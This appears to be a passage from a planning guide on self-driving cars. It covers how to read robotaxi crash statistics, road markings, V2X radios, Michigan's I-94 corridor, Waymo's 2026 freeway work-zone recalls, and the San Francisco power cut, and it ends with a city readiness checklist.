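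The totals also change slowly, because each update includes all the earlier miles. Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes was 92% in its figures to December 2025 and 94% in those to March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). But almost two-thirds of the miles in the June figures were already in the December ones, so the effect of a bad new software version could go unnoticed in the average for months. Subtracting the March total from the June one gives an estimated 23 to 33 injury crashes in about 51 million miles. At Waymo's average rate there would have been 34, so there is no sign that safety worsened in the spring of 2026.

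IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Crashes of driverless cars are also hard to pick out of the reports, because companies record the operator differently. Waymo enters "None" for a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Searching the reports from 2021 to 2024 for "None" would turn up 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

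Tesla's robotaxi figures are the least informative. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but Understanding AI found that the company had blacked out almost everything important in its reports, including what happened. Without knowing how many miles the robotaxis drove, we can't tell whether the lack of injury crashes reflects safe cars or very little driving. The robotaxis also carried safety monitors for much of that time. Figures for Tesla's supervised "Full Self-Driving" feature are no substitute, because a person is there to correct its mistakes.

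China's operators have driven long distances. Baidu announced in February 2026 that its service, Apollo Go, had passed 118 million driverless miles. But the government publishes no crash data, so outsiders cannot tell how many crashes occurred over that distance.

### A checklist for any company's safety figure

1. **Was there a person in the car who could take over?** If so, the figure does not describe driverless operation.
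2. **How many miles, and can outsiders see them?** A crash count without mileage gives no rate.
3. **What counts as a crash?** Check that the company and the benchmark use the same threshold, and whether crashes without contact are included.
4. **Does the benchmark count crashes or crashed vehicles?** A single fleet should be compared with crashed vehicles.
5. **Which people, on which roads?** Look for the same cities, streets and weather, and for any correction for unreported crashes.
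6. **How many crashes lie behind the percentage?** With fewer than about ten, expect a wide margin of error.
7. **Which months and software versions?** Ask for the latest quarter as well as the running total.
8. **Is it crashes per mile or miles between crashes?** Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles between crashes is a 25% cut in crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 adds the same number of miles but is a 50% cut.

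## Inspecting the roads: markings, signs, signals and radio links

Waymo drove its 271.3 million driverless miles on ordinary city streets. In the 2010s, many officials and car executives expected self-driving cars to need road improvements such as freshly painted markings, more uniform signs, traffic signals that broadcast to cars by radio, or even their own lanes. A planner who receives a proposal for any of these today should find out what problem it solves, what it costs, who pays, and whether any self-driving car now carrying passengers depends on it.

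### The complaint about paint

Lex Kerssemakers, Volvo's chief executive in North America, made the best-known complaint at a Los Angeles Auto Show event, while riding with the city's mayor, Eric Garcetti, in a prototype that repeatedly failed to drive itself. "You need to paint the bloody roads here!" he told the mayor, according to a Reuters story published in Fortune as *This Could Be the Biggest Roadblock to Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Elon Musk called faded lane markings "crazy" because they confused Tesla's cars, Claims Journal (2016) reported.

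A year later, Salon (2017) used the Volvo incident as an example of how self-driving cars depend on well-maintained roads. But the mayor was at the wheel, and Reuters described both the Volvo and Musk's Teslas as "semi-autonomous". The incident was good evidence that poor paint hampers driver assistance, but much weaker evidence about cars that need no driver, which usually have more ways to work out where they are.

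According to the Reuters story, carmakers could not repaint 3 million miles of paved American roads, so they were developing better sensors and maps at their own expense.

### How a camera finds a lane

A camera-based system looks for long, thin strips that are brighter than the pavement. Its software marks the parts of the image that probably belong to a lane line, fits a curve through them, and uses the camera's height and angle to convert the curve into distances on the road. It then compares the curve with those from the previous few images, so that one bad image doesn't jerk the steering.

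Wider lines help cameras because a distant line takes up very little of the image. If a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 50-degree view, or about 38 pixels per degree, a 4-inch line 200 feet away is less than 4 pixels wide and a 6-inch line is between 5 and 6. The extra pixels can help when dirt hides part of the line.

A line's contrast with the pavement matters as much as its width. A white line stands out on new black asphalt but can nearly disappear on pale concrete in bright sun. Road crews can fix this by painting black stripes beside or between the white ones.

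At night the camera depends on tiny glass beads in the paint, which send headlight beams back toward the car. Traffic and snowplows wear the beads away. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets a minimum for how brightly lines reflect headlights in its *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the national manual on signs, signals and markings. On most roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, agencies must use a maintenance method designed to keep lines at or above 50 millicandelas per square meter per lux, a measure of how much light comes back.

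That minimum applies "under dry conditions". A film of water covers the beads and scatters the light, so a line that passes on a dry night can be hard to see in the rain. Rain on the windshield is a separate problem that repainting the lines would not fix. When the motoring association AAA simulated moderate to heavy rain in 2021 by spraying water on windshields, cars with lane-keeping systems left their lanes in 69% of the test runs.

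#### What the federal manual recommends

The 2023 manual is the first edition with a part on automated vehicles. It took effect on January 18, 2024, according to the Federal Register (2023), and states then had two years to adopt it or an equivalent of their own. California's version, Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition (DRAFT)* (2024), lists several markings that help automated systems:

- **Chevrons at exits:** stripes fill the triangle between a freeway and its exit ramp, so that a camera doesn't mistake the triangle for a lane.
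- **Paint as well as raised markers:** the small bumps that some states have used as lane lines may supplement paint but not replace it.
- **Contrast markings:** these make lines stand out on light-colored pavement.
- **Uniform broken lines:** the dashes and gaps keep the same lengths from road to road.

These are recommendations for agencies that want to accommodate automated vehicles, so a state can ignore them and still comply with the manual. TxDOT, the Texas transportation department, notes in its edition that the manual doesn't address minimum pavement conditions, maintenance levels for signs and signals, or digital infrastructure. Wisconsin's department, WisDOT, includes the same caution. A highway department could therefore follow every recommendation when it paints a road and then let potholes break up the lines.

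Nearly all of these changes help human drivers, especially older people driving at night, which is a good reason to make them whatever happens to self-driving cars.

### Signs and signals

Self-driving software has trouble reading signs that differ from those it has learned. *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), from California's transportation department (Caltrans), lists location, condition, design and consistent use as the factors that affect whether a system can read a sign. Its final chapter, on automated vehicles, which contains this list, also allows signs with machine-readable codes, as long as people can't see the codes.

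Signs and signals vary because states can amend the federal manual and older equipment stays on the street for years. For example, many Texas cities hang their traffic signals sideways, with red on the left. A system trained only on upright signals might look for red at the top. Once engineers have trained the software on sideways signals, it can recognize them in any city, so differences between states delay a company's first arrival more than its later growth.

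Flickering lights are a less obvious problem. Many LED signals and message boards switch on and off too fast for people to notice. If a lamp flashes 100 times a second and is lit half the time, each dark period lasts 5 thousandths of a second. A camera with an exposure of 1 thousandth of a second can take its whole picture in the dark period and record a working signal as unlit. Engineers can use a longer exposure, compare several frames or, on the city's side, buy lamps that flash faster. (A signal that really is dark, as in a power cut, needs different handling.)

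A city can deal with most of this by choosing suitable lamps and standard signs when the old ones wear out. It doesn't need a special program for self-driving cars, and robotaxis have already gone into service without one.

### How V2X works

V2X is the name for radio messages between vehicles and other vehicles, traffic signals or roadside equipment. A message from a traffic signal works like this:

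1. The signal's controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet, tracks which lights are green and when they are due to change.
2. A radio at the intersection broadcasts that information about ten times a second, along with a small map showing which light governs which lane.
3. The car's receiver checks a digital signature, to rule out a message from an impostor.
4. The car works out its own position and finds its lane on the map.
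5. Its software decides whether to slow down, keep going or warn the driver.

A car traveling at 30 miles per hour, or 44 feet per second, will reach a green light 440 feet away in 10 seconds. If the signal's radio message shows that the green will end in 6 seconds, the car can start to slow gently. A camera would show only that the light was green. But an error of 12 feet in the car's position can put it in the wrong lane on the map, and it might then obey the left-turn arrow while going straight.

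V2X can also warn a car of hazards its cameras can't detect, such as a driver hidden behind a building who is about to run a red light. Some places already use it for purposes unrelated to automation, such as letting emergency crews and school bus drivers turn lights green remotely, according to Route Fifty's *Cars that talk* (2024).

#### A change of standard, and targets without money

The U.S. Federal Communications Commission reserved radio frequencies for V2X in 1999, and the early equipment used a relative of Wi-Fi. In 2020 the commission gave more than half of them to other uses and chose a different standard, based on cellular technology, for the remaining 30 megahertz. The two kinds of radio can't communicate, so cities that had bought the early equipment faced replacing it. FleetOwner's *DOT details plan to deploy V2X technology nationwide* reported that the commission was still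 preparing its final rules in the summer of 2024. The commission adopted them that November.

Carmakers had little reason to install radios during this time. Under President Obama, NHTSA proposed requiring them in new cars, but it dropped the idea under President Trump, according to LAist. John Bozzella, who heads the carmakers' trade group, blamed "regulatory uncertainty" for the slow start.

The US Department of Transportation tried again in August 2024 with a national plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*. The draft targets below come from Electronic Design, and the final ones from a summary published by Publicnow.

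| Share of traffic signals with V2X in the 75 largest metropolitan areas | Draft deadline | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2026 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2029 | 2031 |

The plan also aims to equip 20% of the National Highway System, the country's main roads, by 2028, half by 2031 and all by 2036, according to Transport Topics' *DOT Safety Plan Promotes Wireless Communications on Roadways*. Both signal deadlines slipped by two years before the plan was final. USDOT calls the goals "aspirational" and provides no mandate or dedicated federal funding for them.

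The federal government put some money into early projects. In 2024 the Texas A&M Transportation Institute received $19.2 million for the Houston area, College Station and the roads between them, and Utah's transportation department received $20 million for sites in Utah, Colorado and Wyoming, according to AutoConnectedCar (2024). Grants of this size can equip a few hundred intersections, but the country has more than 300,000 traffic signals.

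Even meeting the 2028 target would not achieve much by itself, because both ends of the link need a radio. If 25% of signals and 10% of cars had one, a message would get through in

0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5%

of the encounters between a car and a signal, if the equipped cars were spread evenly. For messages between two cars the figure would be 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. A self-driving car must therefore be able to handle an intersection without V2X for many years to come. A company that has solved that problem has only a modest reason to pay for the radio, though a fleet operator could equip all of its own cars at once if a city had enough working signals.

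### Maps, the upgrade that companies make themselves

Waymo's cars depend on detailed maps. A crew first drives the streets with laser scanners (lidar) and cameras, and engineers turn the scans into a 3D map of curbs, lanes, signs and signals. On a trip, the car compares what its sensors detect with the map and can work out its position to within inches, even where the lane paint has worn away. It also uses the map to determine where to look for a signal before the signal comes into view.

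The company pays for all of this, so a city does not have to budget for it. But the company also has to keep the map current, which is easier on busy streets. Suppose 200 robotaxis each drive 150 miles a day in a city with 2,000 miles of streets:

200 × 150 ÷ 2,000 = 15

On average, a robotaxi passes each point on the road 15 times a day and can report a new stop sign within hours. A single car serving a rural county with the same length of road would need at least 13 days to drive all of that road once.

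Even a new map can be out of date within hours, as Waymo's trouble with freeway work zones showed. The car has to detect when the road no longer matches the map and rely on its sensors instead. Cities can help at low cost by publishing planned changes to lanes and signals in a form that computers can read. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, without detailed maps of this kind. That could make it cheaper to enter a new area, but it leaves the car more dependent on what it can detect at the time, including road markings.

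### Michigan's equipped lane on I-94

Michigan has tried the country's most ambitious road upgrade, a freeway lane with its own sensors and radios. Governor Gretchen Whitmer announced the plan in August 2020, and the state chose Cavnue, a young infrastructure company, to develop it. The early dates below come from *Cavnue/CAV Corridor*, by the state's economic development agency (MEDC). The later ones come from Cavnue (2024), the federal Permitting Dashboard, Transport Topics' *Michigan County Board Opposes I-94 Self-Driving Corridor* and Chowdhry's *Consor Engineers Acquires Cavnue To Integrate Smart Road Delivery* (2026).

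| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | Governor announces the project |
| April 2022 | State chooses about 25 miles of I-94; Cavnue raises $130 million |
| July 2024 | A 3-mile pilot lane opens to traffic |
| December 2024 | State and Cavnue agree on outline terms for the full corridor |
| April 2025 | Federal environmental review ends, for 39.3 miles |
| May 2025 | Washtenaw County's board votes unanimously to oppose the project |
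| February 2026 | Consor, an engineering firm, announces that it has bought Cavnue |

#### What the lane does

The pilot occupies the left lane of westbound I-94 between Belleville and Rawsonville roads. Flexible posts separate it from the next lane, and poles in the median carry radar, other sensors and wireless radios, according to the Michigan Department of Transportation's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Pilot Project FAQs*.

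The equipment was meant to detect hazards such as debris or a stalled car and warn approaching vehicles. When the lane opened, however, it sent data only to MDOT, so it began as a traffic-monitoring system. Messages to vehicles would come in the "longer term", according to Axios' *First look* (2024). The pilot was designed to interact with Level 2 cars, which people still drive (Michigan Public, 2024).

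The full corridor would run from Ann Arbor to Detroit. Every car could use the lane at first, but the state might reserve it for connected and automated vehicles once enough people owned them, according to MDOT's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor Project*. Cars would enter and leave through gaps of at least 2,000 feet in the posts. At 70 miles per hour, a driver would have about 19 seconds to merge.

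Trucks could not use the lane, though they have perhaps the most to gain from a simple, well-monitored stretch of freeway. This is odd because Cavnue describes the corridor as designed for freight as well as cars and buses, and a trucking company, Landstar, invested in Cavnue. Michigan law keeps trucks in the right-hand lane on this stretch, and MDOT plans to leave them there.

#### Cost and opposition

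Cavnue paid for the pilot and agreed to pay for the full project. Neither Cavnue nor the state has published a full budget. Tyler Duvall, Cavnue's co-founder, spoke of "tens of millions" in private investment. If that covered everything, the 39 miles would cost about $500,000 to $2.5 million a mile.

Much of the opposition arises because a private developer has to earn its money back. A 2021 state law allows a fee for using such a lane, although charging one on an interstate would also need federal approval. Commissioners in Washtenaw County, which includes Ann Arbor, objected that tolls would fall hardest on poorer residents. State senator Jeff Irwin voted against the law because he thought it was neither clear nor controlled, according to Current, a local magazine.

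The project takes over an existing lane because MDOT found there was not enough land for a new one. If the state someday reserved that lane for automated vehicles, everyone else, including drivers who never pay the fee, would have one lane fewer.

#### Results

Neither MDOT's project pages nor Cavnue's own summary reports what the pilot found. It had enough traffic to produce a useful result. Westbound I-94 carries about 100,000 vehicles a day, according to Cavnue. If a third of them used the pilot lane, they drove

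33,000 × 3 × 365 ≈ 36 million miles a year

At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, there would be about 69 crashes a year. The true number is probably lower, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. A year and a half of data could still have revealed a large change in crashes, but not a small one. Figures on how quickly the sensors detected stalled cars would have taken much less time to collect.

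MDOT's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Corridor Project* gave December 2025 as the expected end of the pilot, while Cavnue described a two-year test starting in July 2024. Both dates have passed. MDOT has given no firm date for starting the full corridor and says it is "evaluating the opportunity" to build it.

Some of the expected customers have also shut down or left the business. Of the 11 vehicle companies that MEDC named on Cavnue's advisory committee, Argo AI closed in 2022, the electric van maker Arrival collapsed, and TuSimple gave up self-driving trucks. Waymo began driverless tests in Detroit without waiting for the corridor.

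Cavnue has found other buyers. In March 2026 Tennessee chose it for a pilot on I-40 that will evaluate automated freight technology, according to TDOT's *The Tennessee Department of Transportation Names Firm to Lead Smart Freight Corridor* (2026). A month later it won a contract to monitor I-95 in Virginia. Cavnue (2026) promotes that system as a way to detect incidents, manage traffic and benefit vehicles with and without radios. These uses make a more convincing case for the equipment, because a highway department benefits from them immediately, even if no self-driving car ever uses the road.

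### China equips the roads as well

China's government has made roadside equipment part of national policy. In July 2024 it chose 20 cities and groups of cities for trials of "vehicle-road-cloud integration". Cameras and radar at intersections track moving objects, computers combine the data, and radios send the results to cars. In principle, this lets a car detect objects around a corner and lets many cars share one set of expensive sensors.

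Equipping intersections is expensive. Beijing's 2024 plan called for about 9.9 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) to cover some 6,050 intersections, or roughly $230,000 each, including the supporting networks and computers.

Baidu's large driverless mileage doesn't show whether the policy works, because without public crash data outsiders can't compare equipped streets with ordinary ones. The companies' expansion abroad is better evidence of whether their cars need the equipment. Baidu and its rival WeRide have both taken robotaxis to the United Arab Emirates, where they can't rely on the roadside network that Chinese cities are building. The companies evidently believe their cars can operate without it, though it may make trips smoother or safer.

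### What upgrades would cost a mid-sized city

A hypothetical American city of 300,000 people has 300 traffic signals and 300 miles of main streets. It wants to repaint those streets with durable 6-inch lines and put a V2X radio at every signal.

A 2014 study for AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, put the average cost of equipping a site at about $52,000. Roughly $18,000 was for the radio, its installation and the design work, $31,000 for the data connection, and $3,000 for upgrading the signal's controller. Adding 40% for inflation gives about $73,000. The paint price of $1 per foot is an assumption that a city should replace with prices from its own recent bids.

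| Item | Quantity | Unit price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable lines, four along each street | 6.3 million feet | $1 | $6.3 million |
| Signal radios and connections | 300 signals | $73,000 | $21.9 million |
| Both | | | $28.2 million |

The total is about $94 per resident. If the lines last five years, the paint costs about $1.3 million a year, and a city already spends part of that on ordinary repainting. The table doesn't include maintenance and security updates for the radios. A city whose signals already have fiber-optic connections could save more than half the cost of the radios. At Beijing's price per intersection, equipping the 300 signals would cost about $69 million.

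If the city can afford only paint or radios, paint is the better choice because it helps every driver right away. Radios help only vehicles that can receive their messages, but a few may still make sense on routes where buses or fire engines need green lights.

### Does wide use have to wait for better roads?

People who think self-driving vehicles need better roads can point to camera failures on worn or wet roads and to the federal manual's advice. TxDOT's edition of the manual gives both sides some support, noting that partly automated cars already operate on current roads but that their effectiveness depends on how uniform those roads are.

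Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that robotaxis in cities don't need upgraded roads, because the company built that record on streets with ordinary paint and signals. Forecasts of when robotaxis could spread to similar cities therefore don't need to add years for road upgrades. The evidence is weaker for other places, because companies chose to start on roads that were not the hardest.

Many rural roads have no edge lines, and about a third of American roads are unpaved. The federal brightness minimum exempts roads with little traffic. Phone coverage can be poor, which matters if a stopped car needs remote assistance. A small fleet also takes longer to detect where the map is out of date, and fewer passengers pay for the map's upkeep. California has approved Waymo's cars for rural roads within its permitted area, so the barrier may be more financial than technical. Rural roads carry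 roughly 30% of the miles Americans drive, so self-driving vehicles could reach half of all miles without them, but a promise of service "everywhere" would have to include them.

Snow makes most of these upgrades less useful. It hides new paint, and a signal's radio does not show where the lane is. Fortune (2016) reported that Ford's solution was to scan roads in advance so that the car would know where the hidden lines were. Ryan Eustice, a University of Michigan engineer who worked with Ford, called nationwide driving in all weather "still a Holy Grail". Maps solve only part of the problem, because human drivers tend to follow the tracks of the car ahead, which may run across the buried lines. A robotaxi that keeps exactly to its mapped lane could end up beside a car that is half in it. Better plowing would probably help more than any upgrade to signs, signals or radio links.

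Better roads may matter most for the cars that households buy. A robotaxi company can spread the cost of lidar and mapping over many paid trips a day, but a family car sits parked most of the time, so its maker has more reason to use a few cheap cameras. Those cameras depend more on clear lines and readable signs than lidar and maps do. A Michigan research project, TRB's *Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Readiness Survey*, examines what improvements such vehicles would need from the state's highway department. Until that is known, a forecast for privately owned self-driving cars should allow for the possibility that they work well on a state's best-kept roads years before they work on the rest.

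## Handling road works, power cuts and emergency crews

A road crew can close a lane in minutes, and a power cut can darken hundreds of traffic signals at once. A self-driving car has to cope with these changes the first time it encounters them. Waymo lost its freeway service in 2026 because its cars failed to do so, and those failures show what a city should prepare for.

### A year on the freeways

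In November 2025, Waymo began offering freeway rides to some of its public riders and expanded its Bay Area service to cover the whole peninsula south of San Francisco. Police1 reported that a passenger could ride 45 miles down US 101 from near City Hall to San José's airport. The first known cases of Waymo vehicles entering road works occurred in Phoenix in April 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
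|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned works in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Paused freeway rides and, in June, recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| October 1 to November 6 | Cars entered closed lanes eight times | Updated the software on November 6 |
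| November 9 | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo gave its own account of the spring events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, Barmann (2026) quotes a passenger's post saying that the car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. The June recall covered every Waymo vehicle then able to drive itself on freeways with nobody aboard. The remedy was new software, so no car had to visit a garage. Waymo installed it across the fleet between June 16 and 29. The company began to resume freeway driving on June 25 and announced the return of public rides in late July, starting in Phoenix.

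The fix did not prevent further incidents. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the lanes behind them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

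Waymo updated its software that same day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the second recall report (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that a crew had closed with cones. The California DMV restricted Waymo's permit on November 11, and the company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them.

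The table adds up to 24 entries, and none is known to have injured anyone. Waymo called the latest episodes "largely isolated incidents". But by the same arithmetic as for test miles without a death, the risk of an injury could still be as high as 3 ÷ 24, or about one in eight per entry. Even that assumes the entries were independent, and many were not. Five of the cars in Phoenix went wrong on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three at the same closure near Burlingame. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next can too.

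Human drivers also enter work zones, and about 900 people a year die in work-zone crashes in the United States. Nobody counts how often people drive past the cones without hitting anything, and Waymo has not published its freeway mileage, so outsiders can't say whether its cars enter work zones more often than human drivers do. The DMV acted without that comparison because it had found a repeated fault that put road workers at risk, and the company's first remedy had failed.

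### What Waymo must show before it returns

The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo proves that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's spokesperson as saying that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions". The department has not set a deadline or a required number of test miles.

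The order covers driverless testing as well as rides, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Waymo can therefore gather new evidence on California freeways only with a specialist at the wheel. These tests can show whether the software recognizes a closure, but the specialist will usually take over before they show what the car would have done next.

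Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall for closed freeway lanes covers the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. Waymo had no permanent remedy by November 30, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. By early December it had not announced a return to freeway driving.

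Waymo's first freeway pause lasted about ten weeks, from May 19 to the end of July. The second will probably last longer, because Waymo now has to convince a regulator as well as itself, and two software updates have already failed to stop the entries. A forecast that relies on airport or suburban trips should include a case in which Waymo stays off freeways for much of 2027. The rest of the business is less at risk, since Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

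Waymo's cars have also passed stopped school buses, and most of the violations happened after the company said it had fixed the software. NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles in November. A planner should wait for several months of results before treating a fault like this as solved.

### Why road works are hard

According to the June recall report, the freeway entries happened because the cars sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

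Software has difficulty recognizing a lane closed by cones because a row of cones is mostly empty space. The federal manual on signs and markings allows cones along a closed lane to stand as far apart, in feet, as twice the speed limit in miles per hour. On a road with a 65-mile-per-hour limit, the gaps can be 130 feet, enough for a car to drive through. A person sees a line that nobody should cross, but the software has to detect each cone, decide that the cones belong together, and treat the gaps between them as closed. Cones that have been knocked over, or left behind after the work has ended, make this harder.

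The car's map may also show a closed lane or exit ramp as open. Software that relies too heavily on the map may treat the cones marking the closure as scattered obstacles, but software that relies on it too little may brake on an open freeway because of a single stray cone.

The second cause is how the car chooses a path. Planning software typically compares many possible paths and gives each a penalty for every risk or broken rule. Suppose traffic ahead brakes suddenly. Staying in the lane carries a high penalty because the car might crash, while moving over between two cones carries a lower one because the lane beyond looks empty, so the car moves over. Moving into an empty lane could be the right decision in ordinary traffic, but in a construction zone there may be a worker behind the next truck. Waymo's remedy gave construction zones a higher priority over other freeway hazards.

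Speed makes all of these errors more serious. At 65 miles per hour a car covers 95 feet a second. If it slows by 15 feet per second every second, which is firm braking, its stopping distance is

95² ÷ (2 × 15) ≈ 300 feet

At 25 miles per hour, the same braking takes about 45 feet. On a city street, a car that can't interpret the scene can stop and contact a remote agent for advice. On a freeway, stopping in a lane is dangerous, and the car will have passed several cones before an agent can look at the picture.

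The June remedy therefore also made the cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone, and let remote agents help more once a car is inside one. Slowing down is not always enough. In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### Would shared data have helped?

Highway departments usually know about planned closures before the crew arrives. The US Department of Transportation and its partners have developed a common format for this information, the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), since 2018. An agency publishes a file that computers can read and updates it as conditions change. The entry for one night's work might contain:

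- the road and direction, with coordinates for the start and end of the works
- the starting and finishing times, and whether anyone has verified them
- the status of each lane, such as open, closed or shifted
- any lower speed limit, and whether workers are present.

A few dozen agencies publish feeds in this format, mostly state transportation departments and toll authorities. The country has about 3,000 counties and more than 19,000 cities and towns, so most local street works are missing from the feeds. Freeways are better covered because the states run them. Caltrans, for example, posts its planned lane closures online.

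The Phoenix entries in April are the clearest cases where such data could have helped, because the works were planned and a routing system could have avoided the ramps where the cars made mistakes. Waymo's later changes included better ways to identify "pre-planned construction zones", so the company evidently also thought the data would help. Near Burlingame, data could have helped either by routing the cars off US 101 or by giving the software advance notice of cones.

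But a feed can't replace recognition. Crews start late, finish early or move to another lane, and someone has to enter the change. Suppose a car fails to recognize one closure in 100 and a feed lists 80% of closures correctly. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the car will miss both warnings at

0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002

or one closure in 500. That is a fivefold improvement for little money, but a large fleet would still drive into some closures. No feed would have listed the traffic break on I-280, which the police created on the spot.

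If a car enters a closure, or a remote agent sees one on the car's cameras, the company can block that stretch of road for the whole fleet within minutes. This wouldn't have helped the first car near Burlingame, but it might have kept out the second and third, depending on how closely they followed.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, roughly a third of the city. Traffic signals went dark across neighborhoods. Waymo's cars stopped at many of these intersections, some long enough to block already badly congested traffic. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

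California law requires drivers to treat a dark traffic signal as a stop sign, and Waymo designed its cars to do so. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes sent requests to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, a precaution from the early days of the service. When the power failed, many cars sent requests at once, creating a backlog, and the cars waited in the road for a reply.

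An example with invented traffic figures shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 600 cars are in the affected area, each one asks for help every three minutes, and an agent needs one minute to reply. The cars would generate 200 requests a minute. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide, so even if they all dropped everything else, they could answer only 70. More cars would stop until just 210 were still moving, because 210 cars generate 70 requests a minute. The other 390 would be standing still, for an average of

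390 ÷ 70 ≈ 5.6 minutes

at each request. If the cars asked only once every nine minutes, there would be fewer than 70 requests a minute and the agents could keep up. Reducing the number of questions can therefore do as much as tripling the staff.

Waymo chose to reduce its cars' requests for human checks. It said it would send the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark signals more decisively, and would revise its emergency procedures with the city. The change removes a human check, so the company must be confident that the software can judge a crowded four-way stop by itself. A regulator should ask how many requests the company can answer when every car in a district needs help, because the usual ratio of agents to cars is a poor guide to that.

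Police officers may also direct traffic by hand at a dark intersection, and Waymo's cars have had trouble with that as well. Waymo's other recall of November 19 followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6.

Large crowds cause similar problems even without a power cut. Barmann reports that disabled Waymos were probably partly to blame for heavy congestion in San Francisco on July 4, 2026. Mayor Daniel Lurie then called on state regulators to write rules for robotaxis during large events and emergencies.

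### Duties toward emergency crews

Rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026 let local emergency officials send companies an electronic message marking an area to avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave the area, and no others may enter until the incident is over. A company that ignores the message may lose its permit or face restrictions. Police and firefighters must also have access to a manual override so they can move a car themselves. The DMV is phasing in some of these provisions.

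A message telling self-driving cars to leave or avoid an area would suit a building fire better than a citywide power cut. In the December 2025 power cut, ordering cars out of the affected neighborhoods would have sent hundreds of them through more dark traffic signals, and each signal might have prompted another question to remote staff. Keeping other cars out would still have helped.

A new state law, Senate Bill 1246, adds a fine of up to $10,000 for a company whose vehicle blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reports the same threshold. From 2028, companies must also meet requirements for remote drivers and for technicians near enough to deal with a stranded car. A city attorney should check the act itself for the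 date the fines take effect.

A robotaxi that held up an ambulance for ten minutes could cause a death without reaching the 30-minute threshold. The maximum fine is also small, equal to the fares from 500 rides at $20 each. The DMV's power to restrict a permit is a much stronger incentive, as the freeway order showed.

The law's requirement for local support may do more good than the fine, because a remote agent can't always free a stuck car. Suppose a power cut leaves 60 cars that need a person to move them, and the company has 15 technicians who each take 40 minutes per car, including the drive through traffic. Each technician would have to move four cars, so clearing them all would take 160 minutes. To clear every car within half an hour, the company would need far more technicians with shorter drives, or police and firefighters who know how to move the cars.

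Federal officials have so far relied on persuasion. In the summer of 2026 NHTSA sent self-driving companies a letter urging them to improve how their vehicles interact with emergency crews, according to the Eno Center for Transportation, but the letter set no new standard. In late July Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for these interactions. Mayor Lurie supports the bill. It will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

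### A readiness list for a city

California cities can rely on state rules for some of the items below. Cities in Florida and Texas can't impose their own rules on robotaxis, but they can still publish their data, train their crews, and ask companies for the other items before the companies start service.

| What to prepare | The failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Publish planned closures in the WZDx format, lane by lane, and include ramps | Six cars passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026 |
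| Have crews report when they actually place and remove the cones | A planned time can be wrong, and cars kept entering active closures in the fall |
| Protect workers with a heavy truck and crash cushion as well as cones | Seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area in May |
| Give road crews each company's emergency number, and ask the company to block a road for its whole fleet after one wrong entry | Three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame |
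| Put flooded roads in the same feed as road works | Cars could slow for a flooded lane without stopping |
| Install battery backup at the signals that matter most to buses and fire engines | Signals went dark across San Francisco in December 2025 |
| Ask each company how many requests for help it can answer at once, and rehearse a power cut with it | Cars waited at dark signals because remote agents had a backlog |
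| Name the officials who may send an emergency zone message, and test the system on an ordinary day | The power cut affected a third of the city with little warning |
| Agree on closed streets, pick-up points and a fleet limit before a large event | Disabled cars probably added to the congestion on July 4 |
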